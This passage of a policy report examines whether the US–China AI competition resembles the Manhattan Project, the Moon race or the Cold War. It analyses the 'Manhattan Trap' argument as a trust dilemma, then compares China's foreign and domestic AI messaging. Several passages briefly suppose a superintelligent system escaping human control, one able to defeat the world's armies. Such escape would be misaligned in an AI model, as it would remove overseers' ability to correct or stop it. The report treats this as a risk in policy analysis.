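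The mission itself looks more like a large grants programme than an attempt to build one decisive device before China does. Stan's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (2026) reports that federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to 278 projects by July 2026. The projects came from an open call that drew responses from all 50 states, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). By October there were 297 projects, and the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes their subject as "Super Intelligence (SI) for science", meaning AI in general.

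People have invoked the Cold War for more varied purposes. Joe Biden told the UN in September 2021 that the United States was not seeking a new one, and Chinese officials regularly accuse Washington of a "Cold War mentality". Dario Amodei of Anthropic expressed hope in an October 2024 essay that democracies with a lasting lead in AI might bring about an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Eric Schmidt and two co-authors used the period as a warning in 2025. As Rendall and colleagues quote them, they recalled the slogan "Better dead than Red" and feared that officials in an AI race might similarly accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

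### What happened in the original races

After Sputnik, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. In 1958 US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 by about 1960 and 500 a year or two later. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. In September 1961, after studying photographs from the first spy satellites, the agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was about four, while the United States already had dozens. It went on to deploy 1,000 new Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union in turn built enough to pass the American total by the early 1970s.

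The Manhattan Project also raced against a rival, Germany, that had largely dropped out. Fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first, because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938. But in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and its program shrank to research on reactors. In late 1944, Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project after learning this, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test, and the United States used its bombs on Japan.

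Kuiken is right that intelligence agencies can miss a rival's progress. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most likely date for a first Soviet atomic bomb was mid-1953, and the Soviet Union tested one the following month. But agencies can also overestimate a rival's progress by a factor of a hundred, so the possibility of surprise is as much a reason to improve intelligence as to race.

For long periods of the Moon race, one side competed almost alone. Kennedy set the goal of a landing in May 1961, but the Soviet leadership did not approve a landing programme until August 1964. On 20 September 1963, Kennedy asked the UN General Assembly why the first flight to the Moon should be "a matter of national competition" and proposed a joint expedition. In November, ten days before his assassination, he told NASA to prepare proposals. Congress then barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing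 without its consent. The Soviet programme went ahead in secret and failed, and the government did not officially acknowledge it until 1989, so a government's denial that it is racing is also weak evidence that it isn't.

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated even before either had won the space race. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, they agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit or claim territory on the Moon. Neither knew who would win, so each had something to gain from limiting what the other could do with a victory. In July 1975, six years after the first Moon landing, an American Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soviet Soyuz, and the crews shook hands in orbit.

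### How the comparisons hold up

The table sets AI against the three precedents on six points, taking the nuclear competition as the core of the Cold War.

| | Manhattan Project | Race to the Moon | Cold War arms competition | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish line | A working bomb | A crewed landing and safe return | None set in advance | None agreed |
| Who pays and builds | The government pays and owns; firms and universities build | Same | Mostly governments, through arms makers or state factories | Mostly private companies, with their own and investors' money |
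| Secrecy | Extreme, but Soviet spies got in | American programme open, Soviet one secret | High | Mixed: companies guard methods but publish some models |
| Economic ties between rivals | None; the countries were at war | Slight | Slight | Deep |
| Counting the rival's capability | Impossible until late 1944 | Launches visible, plans hidden | Feasible for missiles after 1961 | Feasible in part for data centres, poor for models |
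| Keeping the prize | Monopoly lasted four years | Prestige, but no control of the Moon | Neither side kept a decisive nuclear lead | Disputed |

Apollo had the clearest endpoint, a Moon landing that anyone could watch on television. The commission's AGI programme would have had no comparable endpoint, because researchers disagree about what counts as AGI. A model might surpass people at mathematics while failing at tasks that a child finds easy, so officials could not easily tell when the programme had succeeded or when it should stop.

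Kuiken is half right about contracts. DuPont, for example, built and ran the reactors that made plutonium for the bomb. But the government paid for the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion at the time, and owned the factories and the bombs. AI companies, by contrast, own their models and sell access to the public. Some are even contributing to the government's Genesis Mission. Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other firms are providing AI tools and compute credits worth $2.4 billion, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. A government that depends on private developers in this way has less power to direct or halt the work than the general who ran the Manhattan Project.

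The Cold War comparison fits worst on economic ties. American trade with the Soviet Union peaked at about $4.5 billion in 1979, while American trade in goods with China was about $580 billion in 2024. AI also ties the two economies together. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report that companies across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models, and that American firms help supply the data Chinese developers train on. Both countries also rely heavily on advanced chips from Taiwan, and Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis there more dangerous.

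The chairmen behind the House report instead compared Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment after a 2012 congressional warning because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to pay to remove it. This comparison fits the contest over standards and customers much better than the Manhattan Project does, but it is no help in thinking about superintelligence.

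Governments can count data centres in satellite photographs and estimate the computing power inside. But computing power does not show how capable the resulting models are. Two laboratories with similar data centres may train models of very different ability, and one may have stolen the other's work. A mistake like the missile gap could therefore last longer in AI, because satellite photographs alone would not correct it.

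Whether the winner of an AI race could keep its advantage depends on whether self-improving AI would make a small lead permanent. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, people who expect this think the leader could then develop weapons that disarm its opponents cheaply. They also assume that the leader stays in control of its own AI systems.

The nuclear record gives some reason to doubt that a lead in AI would bring lasting dominance. The United States alone had the bomb from 1945 to 1949, but it could not stop the Soviet Union from imposing communist governments on eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin. Soviet spies helped to end the monopoly. However, the United States had few bombs at first, and advanced AI, unlike bombs, might design better versions of itself. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that this difference would be enough to secure dominance.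 Rendall and colleagues cite his argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence.

### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the beliefs that would make a state want to race to superintelligence also imply that racing is extremely dangerous. They accept those beliefs only for the sake of argument.

The first belief is that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. This would require a sudden jump in capability, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual one. The second belief is that states understand this and act rationally to survive. If China did not understand it, China would not be racing the United States.

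Suppose both beliefs are true. The state then has to get past a series of dangers:

- **War.** China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. If Chinese spies could steal the results instead, an attack would be unnecessary, but the United States would have no lead. Secrecy is unlikely to help, because a project of this size would show up in its buildings, energy use and supply chains. China might hold back if it expected to win, but then the race would be close and leave no time for safety work.
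- **Loss of control.** An AI system able to defeat the world's armies would be catastrophic if it escaped control. The sudden jump needed for a decisive advantage would also leave the least time to develop methods of control.
- **Power at home.** Whoever controlled such a system could overpower domestic opponents as well as foreign ones. A race fought to protect democracy from China could end with a handful of Americans beyond the reach of courts and elections.

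Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They illustrate the trust dilemma with these payoffs, in which higher numbers are better:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10 for each | 0 for the US, 2 for China |
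| **United States races** | 2 for the US, 0 for China | 1 for each |

If the probability that China holds back is *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* to the United States on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above one ninth, about 11 percent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that inspections need not be perfect, as long as they make each side confident enough that the other is complying.

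The result depends heavily on the value of winning alone, which Katzke and Futerman put at 2. A leader who expected to keep control of the technology might put it at 9, and would then need to be more than 50 percent sure that China would hold back before doing the same. If the value is above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and racing is the better choice however much the leader trusts China. So people who want to race and people who don't disagree largely about how likely the winner is to survive winning. The dangers described above support Katzke and Futerman's choice of a low figure, but the figure itself is only an illustration.

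They also give an example in which a rational state would race. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If it considers those outcomes equally bad, it will build its own. The trap therefore gives a state a reason to seek a verifiable agreement but much less reason to stop on its own.

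The danger of war is uncertain too. Rendall and colleagues think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over apparently harmless research. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a visible leap in a rival's AI might change leaders' minds.

Verification may be the weakest step. Katzke and Futerman accept that a treaty on AI in general would fail, since civilian and military uses are nearly impossible to tell apart. They expect a superintelligence project to be easier to distinguish, because it would need the largest data centres. But companies already use such data centres to train and run commercial products, so inspectors would have to judge what the developers were trying to build. Better algorithms could also allow the project to use smaller data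 centres, so that it no longer stood out.

The argument is narrower than its title may suggest. It applies to the commission's 2024 proposal for a race to something close to superintelligence, but not to the Genesis Mission or to a general wish to stay ahead in technology, which Katzke and Futerman treat as a separate policy.

### Why the comparisons may still be useful

An inexact historical comparison can still lead governments to act. Within a year of Sputnik, the United States had created NASA and the research agency that later funded the forerunner of the internet, and Congress had approved large sums for science education. The Cold War also gave Western governments a reason to act together, and from about 1950 they coordinated limits on exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee known as CoCom. That committee is an obvious precedent for officials who want allies to adopt American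 chip controls.

Funding for national projects like these is not always new or lasting. Darío Gil, who runs the Genesis Mission, has denied reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). If the reports are right, some of the money justified by the comparison with the Manhattan Project has come from other science. Apollo's funding began to fall before the first landing, and NASA's share of the federal budget dropped from over 4 percent in 1966 to about 1 percent by 1975.

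The better defence of the Cold War comparison is that the rivals learned to limit their competition. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline and agreed a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, and in 1972 they signed their first limits on long-range missiles. In a joint statement in 1990, they promised to reduce incentives for a first nuclear strike by favouring weapons that could survive one. They did this without trusting each other or ending their rivalry. An official who calls AI a new Cold War could therefore be arguing for either an incident hotline or a larger budget.

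But those agreements came late. An American plan for international control of atomic energy failed in 1946, and the two countries set up the hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to nuclear war. The 1972 limits came 27 years after the first bomb and relied on satellites to count missile launchers. Governments seeking a similar agreement on AI would need to decide what to count. Compute is probably the best candidate, since it requires large buildings and chips that few factories make, but a limit on it would become less effective as developers learned to get better results from less compute.

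## What does the Chinese government say about AI, abroad and at home?

Chinese officials talk to foreign audiences about sharing AI, governing it together and helping poorer countries use it. In writing to one another, they also discuss international competition, independence from foreign chips and global leadership. The two messages overlap. Since 2025, instructions to Chinese ministries and provinces have also described AI as an international public good, and many of China's appeals abroad for openness concern American policies that Beijing wants to end.

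### The message abroad

Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). His audience came largely from developing countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The day before the announcement, the US Commerce Department had tightened its controls on AI chips. China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations sent the text of the initiative to the secretary-general in a letter of 23 October.

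Much of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) is uncontroversial. The Foreign Ministry asked countries to protect privacy, avoid bias, sort AI systems by risk and keep them under human control. More pointedly, it said all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or "social system". It opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold others back, and opposed disrupting AI supply chains through "unilateral coercive measures". The ministry named no country, but Japan and the Netherlands had recently joined the United States in restricting sales of chipmaking equipment, so readers could easily tell which group it meant.

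On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution that China had proposed on helping countries build AI capacity. It covers only non-military AI and asks states that are ahead to share knowledge and support. It also asks everyone to provide a "non-discriminatory business environment", which Beijing could cite against chip controls. The United States still joined the consensus, as China had for the American resolution that March. In September China followed up with its own plan on infrastructure, training and data, according to Zhang and Chen's *China issues action plan for global AI governance* (2025) in the state newspaper Global Times.

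Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 and proposed a global AI cooperation organisation. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and cited chip shortages and limits on talent exchanges as obstacles. The 13-point action plan from the same day is more practical than the 2023 text. In it, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked leading AI countries to set up joint laboratories, recognise each other's safety assessments and help developing countries assemble datasets, with the UN as the "main channel" for digital governance. In the passage on open source, the ministry called for the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology resources, but each government would presumably decide for itself what is sensitive, and American officials could defend their chip controls on that ground.

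A year later, on 17 July, Xi gave the opening speech himself. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), he said AI should be a symphony of international cooperation rather than "a solo performance by a single country". He asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and warned that unequal access could create a "new historical injustice". He also promised that over five years China would offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars, open AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Arab League, and help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system. The training offer is modest, at about 1,000 places a year for more than a hundred countries.

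The National Development and Reform Commission and other departments issued a cooperation plan that day covering eight areas. According to the Shanghai government, these include better access to data and computing power, international open-source communities and training. China is short of advanced chips, so its offer on computing power may be the hardest to fulfil.

Wang Yi, the foreign minister, spoke about the United States more directly on 23 October 2026. He told two American visitors, John Thornton of the Asia Society and the columnist Thomas Friedman, that China and the United States had "both the capability and the responsibility" to develop and govern AI well together. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that he also wanted them to discuss rules and standards that could apply globally. This is slightly at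 odds with what China tells the Global South, since a small country that hopes for an equal voice at the UN might not want Washington and Beijing to draft the rules first.

On 16 November a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about a declaration on AI that the United States had signed with nine other countries, and whether it would affect the coming meeting between Trump and Xi. The Chinese news outlet Jiemian reports that Mao called AI the common wealth of all humanity and said that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive "small circles". This wording was almost unchanged from 2023. Asked about the summit, Mao said only that the two sides were in touch.

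### What the recurring phrases ask for

In economics, a **public good** is something, such as street lighting, that people can't be kept from using and that one person's use doesn't use up. AI only partly fits this definition. An open-weight model comes close, but a company can shut people who don't pay out of a closed model, and a chip training one model can't train another at the same time. The phrase therefore works better as a request than as a description: the countries and companies that lead in AI should share models, data and training rather than withhold them. Xi used it slightly differently in 2026, presenting China as the donor when he said that it was committed to "providing international public goods relating to AI".

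In *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, a DigiChina forum of China specialists, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thinks Xi borrowed the phrase "global public good" from international statements such as one that Chinese and Western scientists made in Venice in 2024. But those scientists had used it for AI *safety*. Safety research is easy to share because a rival's safer model also protects you, whereas a rival's more capable model may not. Xi had also promised in 2020 that a Chinese Covid vaccine would be a global public good, so he may have been reusing his own phrase.

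When the Chinese government calls for no ideological lines and no exclusive groups in AI, it is asking the United States to stop using China's political system as a reason to deny it technology, and asking other countries to stay out of American-led coalitions on chips and AI. Washington and its allies would have to give up a good deal to comply, while Beijing would give up very little.

To keep AI under human control, China asks developers to build systems that people can review, monitor and trace, and asks governments to prevent misuse. Its texts for foreigners don't say who would check this or what would count as losing control. On military AI, the 2023 Initiative only asks countries, "especially major countries", for a "prudent and responsible attitude", which every army would claim to have.

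**Sovereignty.** In the same document, the Foreign Ministry asked AI suppliers to obey the laws of every country they sell to, and opposed using AI to manipulate opinion or interfere in another state's affairs. This position protects Beijing's power to censor foreign models inside China, and also gives an African or Asian government grounds for complaint if a Chinese supplier ignores its laws.

### What Beijing tells its own officials

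China's State Council set the country's long-term goal in its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). The council wrote that AI had become "a new focus of international competition" and told officials to "firmly seize the strategic initiative". It wanted China to build a "first-mover advantage" in three steps: keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology". It also planned for the core AI industry to grow from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to 1 trillion in 2030. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said that China's core "smart economy" industries were already worth at least 1 trillion yuan. If the two categories are similar, China reached the 2030 target about four years early.

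The council acknowledged weaknesses, including a lack of major original results in theory, algorithms and high-end chips. It also made open source one of the plan's four basic principles, eight years before the Shanghai action plan. But the paragraph on that principle also calls for "civil-military integration", so the openness it describes partly means that civilians and the Chinese armed forces share research and put each other's results to use.

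In October 2018, Xi led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so leaders. He called AI a "strategic handhold" for gaining the initiative in global competition over science and technology, and wanted the core technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands" (translated in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for 'Healthy Development' of AI*, 2018). A few months later, after talking to Chinese officials and reading their reports, a researcher for the Washington think tank CNAS (2019) concluded that China's leaders wanted both to lead the world in AI and to depend less on imported technology.

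The Politburo's next session on AI came in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1. *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), by the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi told his colleagues to "face disparities head-on" and to concentrate on mastering high-end chips and basic software. He wanted China to "firmly grasp the initiative in AI development and governance", which includes taking the initiative in writing the rules. The account ends with a paragraph on helping the Global South, in which Xi said that AI "can be an international public good". Xinhua's 2018 account has no such paragraph, so the cooperative language entered the Politburo's published discussions of AI later than the competitive language.

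The specialists DigiChina consulted drew different conclusions. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society thought the leadership saw falling behind in AI as an existential threat, and summed up its attitude as "game on for AI supremacy". Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought Beijing expected to win by getting AI into factories, hospitals and offices rather than by racing to AGI. Helen Toner of Georgetown University noted that Xi's reported remarks didn't mention AGI, superintelligence or even large language models. Loke's reading fits later policies better than Triolo's, at least if "supremacy" means having the most capable model.

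Four months later, China's State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) turned the emphasis on adoption into targets of more than 70 percent adoption of AI-enabled devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. In it, the council told every provincial government and ministry to support breakthroughs in Chinese AI chips and to develop "internationally influential" open-source projects. It also told them to treat AI as an international public good, push for open-source technology and support the UN as the primary channel for global governance. The cooperative language was therefore part of officials' instructions, though it had no targets like those for adoption.

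The national legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, on 12 March 2026. EUCLERA's English version, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, warns that rivalry between major countries is "more intricate and intense than ever" and calls for China to "secure strategic initiative in fierce international competition". One section is titled "Victory in the Battle for Key Core Technologies". The plan also includes a box on "AI+" global cooperation, with a world AI organisation, shared technical standards and open-source communities. The defence publisher Janes reports that the plan prioritises the Chinese army's move towards "intelligentised" warfare, with AI and autonomous systems.

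Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in the 15th Five-Year Plan, against six in its 2021 predecessor. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), he finds "striking similarities" with the White House's AI Action Plan. Both documents treat AI as crucial to strategic competition, seek to speed up its development and favour open source despite the risks. They differ most on the role of the state. The American plan mainly seeks to remove rules, while the Chinese plan seeks to direct money and organise supply. The Chinese plan is also much more restrained about AGI than American companies are. It encourages "exploring pathways" to AGI, and the writer Johanna Costigan points out that the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose AI", which describes a tool with many uses and doesn't imply a humanlike mind.

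### How translation changes the tone

China may sound more or less aggressive in English depending on the translator. At the April 2025 session, Xi explained what China needed to do to "win superiority" in AI, according to a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, translated the phrase as "gain the advantage". The Chinese noun, *youshi*, allows both, but "superiority" suggests being above everyone else, while a country can have an "advantage" in one area and be behind in another.

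Translations of the Five-Year Plan also differ. EUCLERA's translators wrote that China would take "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) uses "extraordinary measures", which sounds more like a national emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* quotes the aim to "seize the commanding heights", while EUCLERA has China seeking a "dominant position" in technology and "strategic advantages" in industrial uses of AI. The Chinese word is *zhigaodian*, which means high ground from which an army can control the surrounding land. The Congressional Research Service's translation is more literal, but literal translations can also mislead. Party documents describe "battles" against poverty and pollution too, so military vocabulary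 in a Chinese plan is weak evidence of hostile intent.

Translators can exaggerate the cooperative language too. In CSET's translation of the April session, AI "can be" a public good. In Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*, Xi says it "should serve as" one, which is closer to a commitment.

"Controllable" causes the most confusion because it has two meanings in these texts. When Xi says that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable, he is referring to how AI systems behave. When officials call for *zizhu kekong* chips and software, which CSET translates as "autonomously controllable", they mean technology that no foreign government can cut off. Counting every use of "controllable" in the Five-Year Plan as concern about AI safety would therefore overstate that concern.

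Official coverage has a different emphasis in English than in Chinese. DigiChina's editors noted in 2018 that state media often give much less detail in English. In April 2025, Xinhua's Chinese headline put self-reliance first. The headline of the English version, *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025), omits self-reliance, although the article's second sentence mentions it.

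### The two sets of texts side by side

| Subject | To other countries | To Chinese officials |
|---|---|---|
| What AI is | "An international public good" (2025) | "A strategic technology" (2018, 2025); also a public good (2025) |
| Other countries | Partners with "equal rights" (2023) | Rivals in "fierce international competition" (2026); also partners on standards and training |
| Chips and software | Keep supply chains open, remove barriers | Master them at home |
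| Open source | Share AI "under open-source terms" (2023) | Build "internationally influential" projects (2025) |
| Control | AI stays under human control | AI stays controllable, and no foreign supplier can cut China off |
| Armed forces | A "prudent and responsible attitude" (2023) | Civil-military integration (2017), "intelligentised" warfare (2026) |
| Making the rules | The UN as main channel | The UN as primary channel, with China taking "the initiative" (2025) |

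The difference between what China says abroad and at home is largest on chips. China asks other countries to keep selling it advanced technology while planning to no longer need it. American controls explain some of the urgency but not where the ambition came from, though Chinese officials can argue that the controls left them no choice. Triolo notes that officials drafted the 2021 plan before the main chip controls and wrote about semiconductors as an ordinary part of modernisation, whereas the 2026 plan is much more about security. But the State Council already wanted "commanding heights" in 2017, five years before those controls.

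The Chinese government gives foreign and domestic audiences different reasons for its open-source policy. It tells foreigners that open models widen access. At home, a policy on AI in manufacturing, translated in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, aims for a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem. Both reasons can be true. A free model helps a hospital in Laos that could never have paid for an American one, and it also gets the hospital's programmers used to Chinese tools.

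### Conduct that fits badly with the open message

In early 2025, Chinese authorities told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Timsina (2025) summarised in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*. The authorities feared that travellers might reveal confidential information about China's progress, or that the United States might detain executives and use them as bargaining chips. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* adds that there was no formal ban, but officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, where DeepSeek is based, issued warnings.

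The fear of detention had some basis, since Canada had arrested a Huawei executive at America's request in 2018. The fear of leaks is harder to reconcile with the initiative in which China asks the world to "share AI knowledge". Five months after the report, Li Qiang complained in Shanghai about limits on talent exchanges.

China has also used its own supply-chain monopoly, in the rare earths that AI hardware depends on. According to Emmie Hine's article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, China mines about 70 percent of the world's rare earths and processes 90 percent of them. In 2025 Beijing restricted exports of these minerals in retaliation for American tariffs. The pressure worked, and Beijing agreed to ease the restrictions as part of a trade deal in which Washington let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China again. However, China's 2023 Initiative opposes this kind of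 pressure through supply chains.

Purchasing rules also favour Chinese suppliers. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management told DigiChina that the Finance Ministry had proposed a 20 percent price advantage for domestic products when officials compare bids. Some data centres that use Chinese AI chips reportedly pay up to 50 percent less for electricity. The United States also favours its own suppliers in federal purchasing, so this is normal for a large country, but it doesn't match a call to remove barriers.

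The Chinese government objects to "ideological lines" in AI, but since August 2023 it has required public chatbots in China to uphold "core socialist values". Strictly speaking, these positions are consistent, because in the 2023 Initiative the government objects to ideology as a reason for excluding countries and insists that suppliers obey local law. But under these rules, a foreign company can't offer the Chinese public a chatbot that freely discusses the Party's record, however open the market becomes.

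### Sincere, tactical or both

The best evidence that Beijing is sincere about cooperation comes from its domestic texts. Officials who only wanted to impress foreigners would have little reason to tell every Chinese province to treat AI as a public good, or to put a world AI organisation in a five-year plan. The training places and weather-warning systems also cost money. But the domestic texts are public, and officials know that foreigners read them. CSET, for example, translated Xinhua's account of the April 2025 session within two days. Officials could be more or less competitive in private than these texts suggest.

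People who doubt China's sincerity can point out that its requests closely match its needs. China is short of chips and has strong open models, so it benefits when others oppose chip controls and prefer open models. The Jamestown Foundation's *China’s AI Ambitions* describes a Party that wants to dominate the technologies of the future. Some of the publicity for cooperation is also competitive. In Zhang and Chen's article on the 2025 action plan, an unnamed Chinese expert calls the race with the United States "a contest of visions" over whose path appeals to the rest of the world. By July 2026 both governments were running courses abroad or for foreign trainees. Mbachu (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry becomes a battle to export competing tech governance visions*, describes Indonesians and Laotians in Suzhou learning about industrial automation and the Chinese perspective on AI, while young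 people in Burkina Faso take a US-sponsored course built on American technology.

Self-interest doesn't prove insincerity, though. Poor countries may want cheap access to AI, and China may sincerely want to provide it, even though both know that China gains influence. A better test would be whether Beijing keeps to its principles when doing so hurts its interests. If it believes in openness, Chinese companies should keep publishing their best models after catching up with American ones, and Beijing should accept inspections or limits that bind its own developers. If openness is mainly a tactic for a country that is behind, it should fade as the gap closes. Chorzempa notes that the Five-Year Plan leaves companies such as Alibaba free to move towards closed models.

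For now, China appears to be pursuing different goals with different parts of AI. It shares models and training, which wins it friends and requires it to give up relatively little. It guards chips, minerals and what its top researchers know, because those are scarce or give it leverage. Hine's view that the language mixes conviction with strategy fits this pattern better than either explanation alone. The mix probably varies by subject, with strategy more prominent on supply chains and conviction more likely on safety.

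Xi has said nearly the same thing about AI safety at home and abroad. In April 2025 he told the Politburo that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges". Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of the consultancy Concordia AI believe this was the first time the Chinese leadership had called AI's risks "unprecedented". Xi also asked for systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and in July 2026 he asked foreign governments for the same three things. He has not told either audience which risks he means, so it is unclear whether he is worried about AI escaping human control or mainly about crime, job losses and unrest.

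## What have Chinese companies and researchers said about openness and cooperation?

Chinese company leaders and researchers support openness for reasons that only partly match the government's. Company leaders talk mainly about attracting engineers and customers, while researchers talk mainly about dangers that cross borders. Some of the companies also say they are trying to build AGI, a goal that Beijing treats with much more restraint in its plans.

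### What company leaders have said

Liang Wenfeng, the hedge-fund manager who founded DeepSeek, explained his reasons for open-sourcing its models in July 2024, six months before R1 made the company famous. In an interview with a Chinese business publication, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". He thought keeping a model closed gave only a temporary advantage, since OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He saw DeepSeek's staff as its lasting advantage, and said talented engineers enjoy seeing other people build on their work. He also felt that China had relied on Western inventions for thirty years and should start contributing its own.

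Liang was still highly competitive. He said that DeepSeek's ultimate goal was AGI and that Chinese AI could not remain a follower forever. He also promised that DeepSeek would not switch to closed models. He said money had never held the company back, but "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

Two leaders of Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company behind the Qwen models, described the contest differently in September 2025. Joe Tsai, the chairman, told an American technology conference that the winner would be whoever adopted AI fastest, not whoever built the strongest model. Brad Smith of Microsoft had told the Senate much the same, and this view suits both companies because they sell cloud computing. Eddie Wu, the chief executive, told Alibaba's own conference in Hangzhou that AGI was certain to arrive and was only a step towards superintelligence in the strict sense.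 He wanted Qwen to become the Android of the AI era. Google gives away its Android phone software and earns money from the services people use on it, so Wu was proposing to win a market as much as to share technology.

Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, told the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, in June 2025 that Huawei's chips were a generation behind American ones, but that China could compensate by linking many chips together and using better mathematics. He also said that greater openness would help the country progress. Three weeks later, Huawei, which had been under American sanctions since 2019, published the weights of two of its Pangu models.

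The most direct rejection of a race came from Alex Chenglin Wu, head of the start-up DeepWisdom. His July 2026 article, *How the United States and China shape complementary competition in global AI*, argued that the two countries compete but are good at different things. Wu wrote that American companies lead in frontier models, chips and research, while Chinese companies are better at using AI in factories and supply chains. In his view, American advances therefore raise the technical frontier, and Chinese deployment spreads the benefits. The division is less clear than he suggests, because Chinese developers also build models close to the frontier. He also used the article to promote Atoms, an AI product that he said combined the two countries' strengths.

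Chinese organisers launched an International Open Source AI Cooperation Initiative in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, the same day as the government's action plan. According to the Shanghai government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025), the initiative promotes joint development and presents open-source technology as a way to bridge digital divides. The announcement doesn't name the companies behind it or list anything they must publish. It emphasises respect for intellectual property, which became a contentious issue the following year.

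### What the companies released and withheld

DeepSeek has kept Liang's promise so far. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, it has published its models since R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them without paying. In December 2026 it also released the code it uses to run models on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek said Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode, a news site covering Chinese technology. Anyone can download the code, but it is mainly useful to people who own Huawei chips, so the release also helps China do without Nvidia.

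Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released its Kimi K3 model with open weights in 2026. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai have been more selective. They offer both open-weight and closed models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). At the conference where Eddie Wu compared Qwen to Android, Alibaba launched Qwen3-Max, then its most capable model, without publishing the weights. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has kept the main versions of its Doubao model closed.

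The government may not leave the choice to companies. In the same article, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including open ones. One of its sources said that officials had also considered treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences. Officials from the National Development and Reform Commission also attended. That July, the commission issued China's plan for international cooperation on AI, which supports open-source communities. The talks had not produced a rule when Reuters reported on them, and any limits might apply only to future models. Still, the meetings suggest that the government does not see openness as a principle.

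### Why a company would give its models away

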